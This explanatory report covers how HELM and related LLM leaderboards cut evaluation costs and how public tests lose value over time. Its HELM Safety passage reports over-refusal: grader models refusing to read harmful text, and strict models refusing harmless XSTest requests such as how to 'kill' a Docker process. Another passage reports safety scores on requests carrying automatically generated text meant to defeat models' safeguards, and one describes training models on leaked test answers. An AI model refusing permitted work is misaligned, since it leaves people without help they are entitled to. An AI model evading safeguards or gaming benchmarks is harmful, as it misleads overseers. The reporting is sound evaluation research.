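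With these estimates, an evaluator can choose each question based on the model's earlier answers. The most useful question is one that the model has about a 50% chance of answering correctly, since the outcome is then hardest to predict. Under the Rasch model, the information from a question is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.0475 when p is 95%, so one question at 50% gives about as much information as five at 95%.

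The team tested the approach on 22 HELM datasets, with 172 models and 217,268 questions. On average, it needed roughly half as many queries to estimate a model's ability reliably. Stanford CRFM later included the method in HELM's documentation as "reeval".

The evidence that one ability score can summarize a model is weaker. When the Rasch model was tested on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer that it had not been fitted to, it gave the correct answer a higher probability of being correct about 83% of the time. But much of this success came from estimating how hard the questions were, which reveals little about differences between models. The figure rose to 87% when the researchers gave each model a separate ability score for each dataset. A single score is therefore a useful approximation, but it can hide differences that HELM's many scenarios were supposed to reveal.

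Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write new questions at a chosen difficulty. During training, the model received a higher reward when the difficulty predictor's rating of its question was close to the target. This could make replacing leaked questions cheaper, but the predictor may overestimate a generated question's difficulty. Evaluators would still need to check that each question has a correct answer and is as hard for real models as predicted.

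### Choosing questions for each model

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, also selected questions according to a model's ability, but they estimated each question's difficulty and also how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many of the questions that separated models poorly had wrong answers in the answer key. Their method rarely selects such questions, so it avoids some of a benchmark's errors without anyone finding them first.

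The researchers tested the method on versions of six models saved at different points in training. Most questions may be too hard for a half-trained model, while many of the same questions are too easy for the finished version. They compared the method with several earlier ones, each of which used a different number of questions. They measured how much rankings differed between two benchmarks of the same ability and how much scores varied from one saved version to the next. Lower is better on both measures.

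| Questions per benchmark | Ranking error, earlier method | Ranking error, Fluid Benchmarking | Score fluctuation, earlier method | Score fluctuation, Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

With 143 questions, the two methods predicted ranks on another benchmark almost equally well, but Fluid Benchmarking's scores fluctuated about a third as much. On MMLU, its results were also more valid and stable than random selection's, and it used a fiftieth of the questions.

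Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with a single ability score for all six benchmarks, so they fitted a separate score for each. This is another reason to doubt that one number can replace a broad set of scenarios. The experiment was also an unusually favorable case, because models change enormously during training. Telling apart two finished models of nearly equal ability may take many more questions.

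Both methods require existing results from many models, 102 in the case of Fluid Benchmarking. A new or secret test has no such record.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided this requirement with optstop, a free tool released in August 2026. Evaluators often repeat each task several times because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. They usually fix the number of repetitions in advance, even though some results become clear much sooner. After 100 independent attempts, a success rate of 95% has a margin of error of about 4 points, while a success rate of 50% needs more than 500 attempts to reach the same precision.

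AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the optstop tool keeps updating a credible interval, the range in which the model's true performance probably lies. It stops testing when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to its planned end. The tool applies these rules to repeated attempts at one task and to whole groups of tasks.

AISI tested the tool under nine conditions, using pass-or-fail results, ratings and continuous scores at three levels of performance. It saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts without changing the overall conclusions. The planned evaluation had 200 tasks with ten attempts each, or 2,000 in total, according to the accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*. A saving of 97% leaves 60 attempts, so at least 140 of the 200 tasks were never tried. Sixty attempts may be enough to estimate an average, but not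 to find out which tasks a model can do.

The savings also depend on how wasteful the original plan was. An evaluator who had planned two attempts per task would have less to cut than one who had planned ten. AISI recommends running the tool on a completed evaluation first, to check whether stopping early would have changed the result.

A model that completes a dangerous task once in 200 attempts has a success rate of only 0.5%, but that one success may be what the evaluator most needs to know about. Optstop therefore requires more data before it stops when the estimated rate is below 1%. This makes a mistake less likely, but no stopping rule can detect a success that would have occurred only in a canceled attempt.

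### Why agents changed the bill

Agents are AI systems that use tools and take many steps to complete a task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a separate project from HELM, tests them on tasks such as fixing software and finding information on websites. Its organizers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face.

HAL's cost was close to HELM's $38,001 but paid for far fewer results. HELM's commercial models answered about 9.1 million queries for less than half a cent each, while one HAL attempt cost about $1.84, roughly 400 times as much. An agent attempt contains many queries and gives much more information than one multiple-choice answer, so the higher price doesn't mean that HAL was wasteful. But at that price, evaluators can no longer add thousands of questions at little cost.

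Longer tasks raise the cost further. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. A single one-week task could use a substantial fraction of the 12.2 billion tokens in HELM's entire first report. Evaluators can save money by stopping agents early, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that this changes how capable the agents appear.

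Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. On a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42% of the time.

Agents also need repeated tests. Hugging Face cites an agent benchmark on which success fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times. Repeating all of HAL's first tests eight times would cost about $320,000. Shortening agent benchmarks helps less than shortening HELM did. One method keeps only tasks completed in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, by the same logic as choosing questions with a 50% chance of success. This cuts the number of tasks by a factor of 2 to 3.5, compared with 100 to 200 for older benchmarks.

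### When more kinds of tasks are better than more tasks

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied how to get more information from such an expensive test. It analyzed 29,923 HAL attempts with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions.

They separated lasting differences between models from differences that depend on the scaffold, benchmark or task. Their reliability measure runs from 0 to 1:

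reliability = lasting differences between models / (lasting differences + other variation that affects the ranking)

These quantities are all variances, which measure how much scores vary. Adding tasks averages out the variation between tasks, but not the advantage a model gets from a particular scaffold. Suppose the variance from lasting differences is 1 and the variance from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds is 2. With two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 2/2), or 0.5, however many tasks the evaluators add. With four scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.67.

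HAL's benchmarks were very reliable for ranking complete systems (a particular model with a particular scaffold), with reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. For ranking the models themselves, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. An unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the model figures by less than 0.10, and on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, only from 0.148 to 0.153. The rankings were therefore much more trustworthy for a company choosing a finished product than for a researcher comparing the underlying models.

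Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of HAL tests cost more than $47,000. The researchers estimate that running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144, or 83% less, and give a reliability of about 0.71.

This agrees with the finding by Perlitz and colleagues that different scenarios matter more than additional questions. But pooling is useful only when the goal is a general ranking. Someone who needs an agent for customer service gains little from tests of competitive programming. The benchmarks also need some models and scaffolds in common so that researchers can separate their effects. The projections assume that setting up a new benchmark costs nothing, so they understate the cost of variety.

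Hardy and colleagues also compared their estimates of model ability with rankings on four agent benchmarks that they had not used to make the estimates. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement averaged 0.789 for their estimates and 0.463 for a simple average of HAL scores. Both sets of scores came from the same nine benchmarks, so the difference supports their statistical adjustments more than it supports pooling the benchmarks. Three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

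### Costs that sampling does not reduce

Sampling reduces costs that grow with the number of answers, including API fees, computing time and payments to graders. It doesn't reduce the work of building a test, which is the same for one model as for 30. For one of HELM's disinformation tests, the team sorted 261 headlines about COVID-19 and climate change into 87 groups by hand and, for each group, wrote a statement that its headlines supported.

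Adding variety can increase the cost of an evaluation, because each new scenario needs a suitable dataset, permission to use it, a prompt and a scoring rule, whether the evaluators plan to ask 20 questions or 1,000. HELM's team could not redistribute some datasets for legal reasons, so anyone who wanted to repeat those tests had to obtain the data separately. Cheaper queries make a broad benchmark more affordable to run, but they don't remove the work of setting up each new scenario.

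Having people grade fewer answers saves money, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good summary or a harmful answer and check that graders apply the standard consistently. Using another language model as the grader reduces the labor, but evaluators then have to check that model's grading too.

A broad evaluation needs upkeep after the first results. When AI21 Labs' service returned errors in 2022, HELM's team had to contact the company and leave gaps in the results. Staff also have to connect new models to the software, fix tests that stop working and investigate implausible scores. Flash-HELM could cut the number of queries for a weak model by a factor of 200, but it doesn't reduce the time needed to repair a broken connection.

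## From one benchmark to many dated leaderboards, 2023 to 2025

In 2022, Liang and colleagues intended HELM to be "continuously updated with new scenarios, metrics, and models". The team kept adding models, usually within weeks or months of their release. But it put most new scenarios on separate leaderboards and stopped measuring most of the original seven properties side by side for text models.

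The original benchmark, which the team later called HELM Classic, grew for one year. Stanford CRFM's *Releases*, the release notes for HELM's software, lists new results for Cohere's Command and Aleph Alpha's Luminous, followed by models from AI21 Labs and Writer, and then Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2. Next came open models such as Alpaca, Falcon and Vicuna, and finally Mistral 7B. The benchmark covered 67 models by the time Zhang and Hardt studied its rankings.

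Contributors also added code for many new scenarios in 2023, including 31 from CLEVA, a collection of Chinese-language tests. Anyone could run them, but the official results in that year's notes were for new models. The last version of HELM Classic came out on 17 November 2023, exactly a year after the launch, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, an unofficial wiki article. A smaller benchmark, HELM Lite, replaced it a month later.

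### The new leaderboards

The Stanford team and its partners built a series of leaderboards with the same software. Several measure "aspects", broad properties such as fairness or reasoning that one or more datasets can test.

| Leaderboard | First results | Models | What it measured at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Classic | November 2022 | 30 | 42 scenarios, with seven kinds of metric on the 16 core ones |
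| HEIM (text-to-image models) | 2023 | 26 | 62 scenarios, 12 aspects |
| HELM Lite | December 2023 | 30 | 10 scenarios, one accuracy metric each |
| HELM Instruct | Early 2024 | 4 | Following instructions |
| HELM MMLU | May 2024 | 22 | Accuracy in 57 subjects |
| VHELM (vision-language models) | 2024 | 6, later 22 | 21 datasets, nine aspects (in the 22-model version) |
| HELM Safety | November 2024 | 24 | Five benchmarks, one main score each |
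| HELM Capabilities | March 2025 | – | Five scenarios, one main metric each |
| MedHELM (medicine) | 2025 | 9 | 35 benchmarks |
| AHELM (audio-language models) | 2025 | 14, plus 3 simpler systems | Ten aspects |
| HELM Long Context | September 2025 | 11 | Five tasks, one main metric each |
| HELM Arabic | December 2025 | 17 model families | Seven benchmarks |

The figures for HEIM, Capabilities, MedHELM and AHELM come from the wiki article and are less certain than the rest. The table is also incomplete. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists ten papers that used the software, including studies of business tasks and of reasoning about tables.

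Some of these leaderboards were updated often. HELM Lite went from version 1.0 to 1.13 in about 13 months, HELM Safety from 1.0 to 1.17 in just over a year, and HELM Capabilities from 1.0 to 1.15 in eight months. This suggests one or two updates a month, but there may have been fewer. Stanford NLP's archive for AIR-Bench, another HELM safety leaderboard, skips from version 1.1 to 1.4.

HELM's dated releases could follow new models fairly closely, but the tests changed much less than the models. HELM Safety grew from 24 models to 81 by version 1.17, according to the data in Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, while still using the same 100 prompts from that benchmark.

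### What happened to the seven metrics

HELM Lite ended the attempt to measure every property on every scenario. It gives each scenario one accuracy metric, such as exact match or F1, and ranks models by those metrics alone. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, call the original benchmark elegant and comprehensive but "quite heavyweight", and they explain most of the cuts:

- *Robustness and fairness.* These scores had followed accuracy closely in 2022, so the team stopped altering the questions.
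- *Calibration.* Many newer models did not supply the probabilities needed to measure it.
- *Bias and toxicity.* HELM Lite covers only capabilities. The team planned a separate safety benchmark with MLCommons, an AI industry consortium.

The team also tested each model with one set of solved examples instead of three. On a scenario with 1,000 questions, these changes reduce 9,000 queries to 1,000. Dropping information retrieval, which was very expensive, saved more. The team used the savings to add medicine, law and translation.

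The post gives no reason for leaving efficiency out of the ranking. The MMLU results that *Beyond Arrow* analyzed include response times, so HELM was still recording it.

Dropping robustness makes sense if the goal is a broad ranking, but buyers are no longer warned that a particular model, like TNLG v2 on NarrativeQA, does much worse when people make typos. HELM dropped calibration because developers restricted access, even though calibration was one of the few metrics that accuracy couldn't predict in 2022.

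*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) came out 11 months after HELM Lite and combines five existing benchmarks. Three consist of harmful requests or attempts to provoke harmful answers, and a fourth, BBQ, tests for social stereotypes. The fifth, XSTest, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Docker process (a running program). Each benchmark has a main score from 0 to 1, and the overall score is the average of these five scores.

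A separate safety leaderboard replaced HELM's earlier method of looking for bias and toxicity in the answers to ordinary tasks, which had revealed little about toxicity in 2022. But a company that wants a model to be both accurate and safe now has to consult two leaderboards, and the model version it plans to use may be on only one of them.

The safety results also show why other properties cannot be assumed to correlate with accuracy as robustness does. Kaiyom and colleagues compared nine models' scores on ordinary harmful requests from HarmBench with their scores on versions that had an automatically generated string of text added to defeat the models' safeguards. Higher scores indicate safer responses.

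| Model | Ordinary requests | Requests with added text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.727 | 0.630 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.633 | 0.281 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 17 points higher on safety than the small Llama 3 model on ordinary requests, but Llama 3 was slightly ahead with the added text. Scores fell by 25.9% on average, but by only about 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. A robustness test could therefore change which model someone chooses if they expect deliberate attacks. This doesn't contradict the HELM Lite team, whose argument covered only the simple alterations of 2022.

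Four of the five benchmarks require grading free-form answers, so Kaiyom and colleagues averaged the grades from two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They rejected other graders partly because those models sometimes refused to read harmful text. In the worst case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet successfully graded only 72.8% of one weak model's answers. Such failures are especially damaging because the ungraded answers are likely to be the most harmful ones. Both chosen graders were also among the 24 models in the ranking and might have favored their own answers, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first.

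HELM Capabilities replaced HELM Lite in March 2025 and kept one main metric per scenario. Its five scenarios cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, dialogue and instruction following. The team selected them partly because leading models had not yet saturated them.

### Why VHELM looked more like the original

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. *VHELM* (2024) evaluates 22 of them on visual perception, knowledge, reasoning, bias, fairness, multilinguality, robustness, toxicity and safety. Four of these were among HELM's original seven properties. As far as the researchers could find, nobody had published results on bias or multilinguality for any of the 22 models.

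Even so, VHELM assigns each of 21 existing datasets to one or more aspects rather than measuring every aspect on every dataset. Two sets of questions about pictures, A-OKVQA and VQAv2, come closest to the 2022 design, because models also answer versions with typos (for robustness) and versions in African American English (for fairness). Bias, toxicity and safety are each measured with a single dataset.

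Some aspects also changed meaning. The 2022 toxicity scores measured toxicity in a model's own outputs. VHELM's toxicity dataset tests whether a model can identify hateful memes, so a good score mainly shows that the model can recognize offensive material. A model that does this well could still write offensive text.

GPT-4o came close to leading on most aspects but did less well on bias, robustness and toxicity. Smaller, cheaper models such as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash did significantly worse than their larger versions on the bias dataset, but not on the other aspects. A buyer who compared only perception and reasoning might have missed this gap. But the bias dataset tests a narrow set of questions, such as whether a person in a picture is a dentist or a dental hygienist, so the result may not apply to bias in general.

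VHELM could keep nine aspects partly because each took few resources to test. It reused existing datasets, took at most 1,000 questions from each, gave models no solved examples and avoided human graders. HEIM and AHELM cover a similar range of aspects for models that generate images or process audio. Multi-metric evaluation therefore continued for these kinds of models, while for text models HELM divided the same concerns among several leaderboards.

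### How the team made a release

Each leaderboard's curators decide which tests and models to include. Kaiyom and colleagues began with a list of risks from developers' usage policies, consulted a survey of safety benchmarks, and chose prominent models based on their results on popular tests of ability. In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia chose models that had done well on HELM Capabilities.

This selection saves money, but it excludes any model that handles long documents well and other tasks poorly. That exclusion is one reason it is hard to judge how much the long-context ranking adds. Stanford CRFM (2025) reports a correlation of 0.90 between this ranking and the HELM Capabilities ranking, so the order of these models was already largely known. The scores were more informative. The best model scored only 0.256 out of 1 on a task that required finding and repeating one particular reply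 from a long conversation.

The curators record their choices in files. According to Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards*, each version of a leaderboard has a configuration file that lists the tests to run and a schema that controls how the results appear. To repeat a release, an outsider picks the matching files, names a model and runs three commands, which query the model, summarize the results and display them. The standard settings use one set of solved examples and up to 1,000 questions per test.

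The team then publishes the results and the details of each run. For a February 2025 release on table reasoning, Stanford NLP's archive contains 260 megabytes of data on the runs and 11 megabytes of specifications. Another file links each run to the batch it came from, so a release can combine new runs with older ones and the team doesn't have to retest every model whenever it adds one. As in 2022, readers can open individual prompts and responses.

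Companies helped pay for several leaderboards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other developers gave the HELM Lite team free credits to test their models, and Together AI paid to test the open ones. HELM Long Context was a collaboration with the luxury goods company LVMH, with money from a corporate partner program at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It does not test documents with images, realistic conversations with users or tool use, although all of these matter in business.

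HELM Arabic raises a more serious conflict of interest than the LVMH ranking, in which LVMH had no model. Stanford produced HELM Arabic with Arabic.AI, whose model, LLM-X, came first overall and on six of the seven benchmarks. The Stanford CRFM team also turned off extended reasoning in the tests and excluded models that cannot work without it. This puts the remaining models on a similar footing but removes some possible rivals to LLM-X. Readers can check the published answers for errors, but they cannot check how the excluded models would have done.

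### How long new models waited

A dated leaderboard is useful for choosing a model only if it covers models that are still available. For five prominent models, the delay between public release and the first HELM results in the release notes ranged from about a week to nine months.

| Model | Public release | First HELM results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | HELM Lite, 19 December 2023 | 280 days |
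| Mistral 7B | 27 September 2023 | HELM Classic, 17 November 2023 | 51 days |
| GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | 6 November 2023 | HELM Lite, 19 December 2023 | 43 days |
| Claude 2.1 | 21 November 2023 | HELM Lite, 19 December 2023 | 28 days |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11 December 2023 | HELM Lite, 19 December 2023 | 8 days |

HELM's software could query GPT-4 several versions before the team published any results for it, so missing code doesn't explain the whole delay. The short delays may be unusual, because most of them end on the day HELM Lite launched, when the team had a strong reason to include the latest models.

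Specialized leaderboards could take much longer to cover a model. GPT-4.1 came out on 14 April 2025, but HELM Long Context did not publish results for it until 29 September, 168 days later. By then the model had already appeared on HELM Capabilities. HELM Safety published results for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 8 November, 141 days after its release. Anthropic had released a new version under the same name 17 days earlier, and Kaiyom and colleagues warned that the top score belonged to the older version.

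HELM Arabic shows how differences in the models' ages can distort a comparison. Open Arabic-specific models did worse than general multilingual ones. But the newest family in the Arabic group, AceGPT-v2, dated from October 2024, 14 months before the leaderboard appeared, while the general group included GPT-5.1, which was about a month old. Stanford CRFM acknowledges that age may explain the gap, so the result can't show whether specializing in Arabic is a disadvantage. This may not be the curators' fault, since they could test only the models that developers had released.

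### The case for curation

In return for the delay, readers get results they can compare. For HELM Long Context, Mai and Attia gave all 11 models the same questions. Developers had already published long-context results for ten of these models, but the results were hard to compare because two popular tests existed in several versions and different developers had used different ones. Google had used an internal version of one test that outsiders could not obtain, and Meta did not specify which version of another it had used for Llama 4.

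The same problem affected MMLU, even though nearly every developer reported a score on it. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes developers for using non-standard prompts and cites a Google post about Gemini as an example. HELM gave all models the same simple prompts and published their accuracy on each of the 57 subjects, whereas HELM Lite had used only five.

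Uniform prompts continued to cause trouble, especially for chat models. HELM Lite's tests expected short answers in a fixed format, but chat models tended to add explanations. Even after the team added a general instruction to follow the format of the examples, a model could lose credit for a correct answer with too much text around it. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 for this reason. Liang and colleagues defend the strictness by arguing that a program reading the output needs the right format, though a person would not. The ranking therefore matters little to a company that wants a chatbot for its customers.

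Later leaderboards such as HELM Arabic and VHELM avoided part of the problem by giving models no solved examples. The VHELM paper argues that ordinary users rarely include examples in their prompts.

Published prompts and responses let a reader distinguish a wrong answer from a badly formatted one. Some of HELM Lite's scores were lower than those the models' developers reported, and the HELM team often couldn't tell why because the developers had not published their prompts. Publishing the questions, however, means they may end up in the training data of later models.

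Open records also make it possible to correct mistakes, and HELM's team did so publicly several times. In 2023 it found that when a solved example had several acceptable answers, the software joined them into one. The team fixed the error and replaced the affected results for AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and Writer's Palmyra. It later corrected how the software counted ties in win rates, according to the release notes in Safety CLI's *Crfm-helm* (2024).

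HELM Arabic had a more basic error. Some questions in two of its benchmarks, ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA, ask about a passage of text, but a bug left the passage out of the prompt. The team disclosed the bug in an erratum on 3 June 2026, two days after it stopped adding new results, and corrected the scores in version 2.0 of the leaderboard.

The erratum came more than five months after the first results, although anyone who opened an affected prompt could have noticed the missing passage. The team describes the score changes as slight. Its original post still discusses the version 1.0 results, including LLM-X's first place on MadinahQA, so readers have to go to the leaderboard for the corrected figures.

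## How a fixed public test loses value with time

HELM Arabic's first scores were wrong when published because of a bug. A correct score can also become misleading later, even if the test doesn't change. New models may have trained on the questions, a model or scoring tool may change but keep its name, and the questions may become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

### Questions that models have already seen

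Developers usually revealed little about their training data, so in 2022 Liang and colleagues could not check whether it included HELM's questions. They could only flag the cases that developers had disclosed.

Anyone can download HELM Lite's questions and answers. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained models on them to see how high a model could score by cheating. They used six small versions of three older models (BART, T5 and GPT-2), none with more than 220 million parameters. They trained each model on one of the ten test sets in one experiment, and on nine in the other, holding back the tenth.

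| HELM Lite test | Best official score, 1 May 2025 | BART, 139 million parameters | BART, 23 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9% | 87.0% | 82.8% |
| LegalBench | 75.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| MATH | 92.0% | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| NaturalQuestions without a passage | 50.2% | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| Translation | 26.2% | 66.1% | 90.6% |
| OpenBookQA (held back) | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |

The larger BART model beat the best official score on all nine tests whose answers it had seen, and the smaller one did so on eight. Neither model answered any OpenBookQA questions correctly.

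That zero exaggerates the contrast, because OpenBookQA has four options per question and random guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores zero is probably not choosing an option at all. A developer who wanted to cheat would start with a capable model, which would still get believable scores on the tests it had not been trained on.

The researchers also ran HELM Lite's scoring themselves, whereas the Stanford team chose the models on the official leaderboard and published their answers. A translation score of 90.6% would have looked suspicious there next to a previous best of 26.2%. The experiment shows that HELM Lite's scores can't distinguish memory from ability, but not that any listed score came from cheating. Hasan and colleagues call their setup a worst case. They recommend supplementing public test sets with private or changing ones and developing ways to detect earlier exposure.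 *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, points out that evaluators can sometimes find contamination afterwards but can't undo it.

Comparing rankings on public and private questions is one way to look for contamination in real models. For *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Fudan University collected 78,009 exam questions from Chinese universities and used a language model to expand them into a private bank of over 220,000. Each model answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.714 with the English part of AGIEval, a fixed public test, and at 0.657 with both AGIEval's Chinese part and C-Eval, another fixed test.

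The researchers blame contamination for the mismatch, but these correlations come from only six models. Two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation at least this far from zero 11% to 16% of the time. The ranks printed in the paper for six models also imply different correlations, 0.60 with C-Eval and 0.89 with AGIEval, so the stated correlations may describe a different six.

In a second, more direct test for leaked questions, Zhang and colleagues asked models to fill in missing parts of 1,000 questions from each source, which should be easier for a model that has memorized them. Together, six models completed 743 questions from AGIEval's Chinese part and 656 from C-Eval, compared with 494 from the private bank. This suggests that some of the public Chinese questions had leaked.

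However, contamination alone doesn't explain the rankings. The six models completed 509 questions from AGIEval's English part, hardly more than from the private bank, but its ranking of the models matched the private test's only slightly better than the Chinese tests' rankings did. DeepSeek-V3 completed more C-Eval questions than Doubao 1.5 (136 against 117), but C-Eval ranked DeepSeek two places lower than the private test did and Doubao two places higher. The tests also differ in subject matter and scoring, and the top three models were within 1.5 points of each other on the private questions.

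### Models that change under the same name

HELM's team expected any changes in commercial models to be gradual. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found a much more sudden change. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of the numbers were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

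The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's March version did so, in answers that averaged 638 characters. The June version's answers averaged four characters, enough for only a yes or no. It called 98.7% of the numbers composite, and giving that answer every time would score 50%.

The article *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that this was a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. Developers regularly train released models further, which can change how a model responds to a prompt without removing its abilities. The article was responding to the study's first version, which tested only prime numbers. On that test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The critics tried 500 composite numbers with no factors below 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime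 and the June version called almost all of them composite, so both seemed to be guessing.

Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, but most of these were easy to recognize. In the range they used, 1,000 to 20,000, about two-thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that recognized only these and called every other number prime would score about 84%, the same as the March version of GPT-4. That score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could ever test large numbers for primality. GPT-4 was also better in June at answering questions that combine several facts, so it did not decline on everything.

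The cause matters less for a leaderboard than for a claim about ability. HELM measures what a model does with a fixed prompt, so a March score on this task would not have applied to the June version. Recording the exact version helps, and OpenAI gave its versions dated names. But according to the same critics, it kept each version available for only a few months, after which nobody could repeat the test.

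Open models can also vary when evaluators use them through a commercial service. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) warns that a service may run a compressed version of a model to save money, and cites HELM as one benchmark this could affect.

### Scoring tools that change

HELM's toxicity scores also depended on Perspective API, which its maintainers sometimes retrained without telling users. In April 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the text that 37 models had already written for HELM's RealToxicityPrompts test (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The text was identical, so any change in the results had to come from the tool. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and there were 24 changes in rank.

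| Model | Toxic outputs, HELM's score | Toxic outputs, new score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 35 | 23 |
| text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 32 | 27 |
| Anthropic's model | 9.3% | 9.5% | 26 | 31 |
| text-davinci-002 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 31 | 34 |

After the re-scoring, text-davinci-002 fell three places although its score stayed the same. Text-curie-001 rose 12 places on a change of only 1.7 percentage points, so the new ranking makes the changes in score look larger than they were. The least toxic models, mostly Cohere's, hardly moved. The researchers worked for Cohere and its research lab, but Cohere's models had already led before the re-scoring.

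HELM was less than six months old at the time. It had scored each model when that model joined the leaderboard, so older models had results from an older version of the toxicity-scoring tool and tended to look more toxic than they would have under the new one. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that HELM keep a fixed set of texts, score it again whenever a model joins, and re-score every earlier model if the scores for the fixed set have changed.

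HELM's published outputs make this repair easy, but it requires Perspective API. The service's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day, after which nobody will be able to score a new model on HELM's original toxicity scale.

Language also changes. In Britain, "gammon", a word for ham, became a political insult, and a hate speech test written before then would miss it. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and on sentences containing newly coined words, then compared these rankings with those from four fixed tests. The eight correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and all their 90% confidence intervals include zero. The study therefore can't show that success on a fixed test predicts failure on newer language, but it gives users little reason to assume that success will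 carry over.

### Scores too high to separate models

SimpleSafetyTests is one of the three HELM Safety tests that Stewart and colleagues found saturated. Models typically score about 93% on its 100 harmful requests, with a margin of error of about 5 points, and a perfect score is only 7 points higher. Most differences between good models are therefore too small to trust. The test can still reveal an unusually unsafe model, since a score of 70% would stand out.

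The curators kept this test but changed their tests of ability. By May 2025, the best scores on HELM Lite had reached 97.2% on OpenBookQA and 95.6% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. HELM Capabilities, launched two months earlier, gave models room to score higher again, but its averages aren't comparable with those from HELM Lite.

Keeping questions secret doesn't prevent saturation. On LLMEval-Fair's private questions, the leading models' scores also leveled off at around 90%.

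### Old and new safety questions compared

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested whether new questions would change a safety ranking. A language model wrote harmful requests based on documented AI incidents. The researchers removed the invalid ones and selected a set that was difficult, varied and good at separating models. They compared the results with those on aiXamine, the same group's fixed leaderboard.

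Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For safety it was −0.016, so the rankings put about half the pairs in opposite orders, as one would expect if they were unrelated.

Most of the apparent decay came from averaging two different properties, not from the age of the questions, and a new leaderboard could have the same flaw. Seven of aiXamine's nine safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other two run automatic filters over whatever the model writes, and models that refused more tended to do worse on them. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.670, which means about five pairs in six kept their order.

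HELM Safety agreed more closely with SSP-Bench's new ranking than aiXamine's overall safety score did. For the ten models that HELM Safety shared with SSP-Bench, its published average had a tau of 0.600 with the new ranking, so about four in five pairs of models kept their order. The figure is imprecise with so few models, but it is evidence that HELM's older public questions still have some use for ranking. HELM's average also combines tests of different properties, including XSTest, which had a tau of −0.511 because strict models also tend to refuse its harmless requests.

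The new questions produced much larger gaps. GPT-4o's safety score fell from 97.3% on the fixed tests to 68.0%, and Llama 3.3's fell from 93.8% to 51.7%. Part of this comes from the design, which favored questions on which models disagreed. The exact scores are also doubtful, because the paper elsewhere reports 42.0% for GPT-4o from the same grading model and gives two figures for Gemma 3 (27B), 85.5% and 13.5%. That difference is large enough to change Gemma's rank.

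### What a new edition can repair

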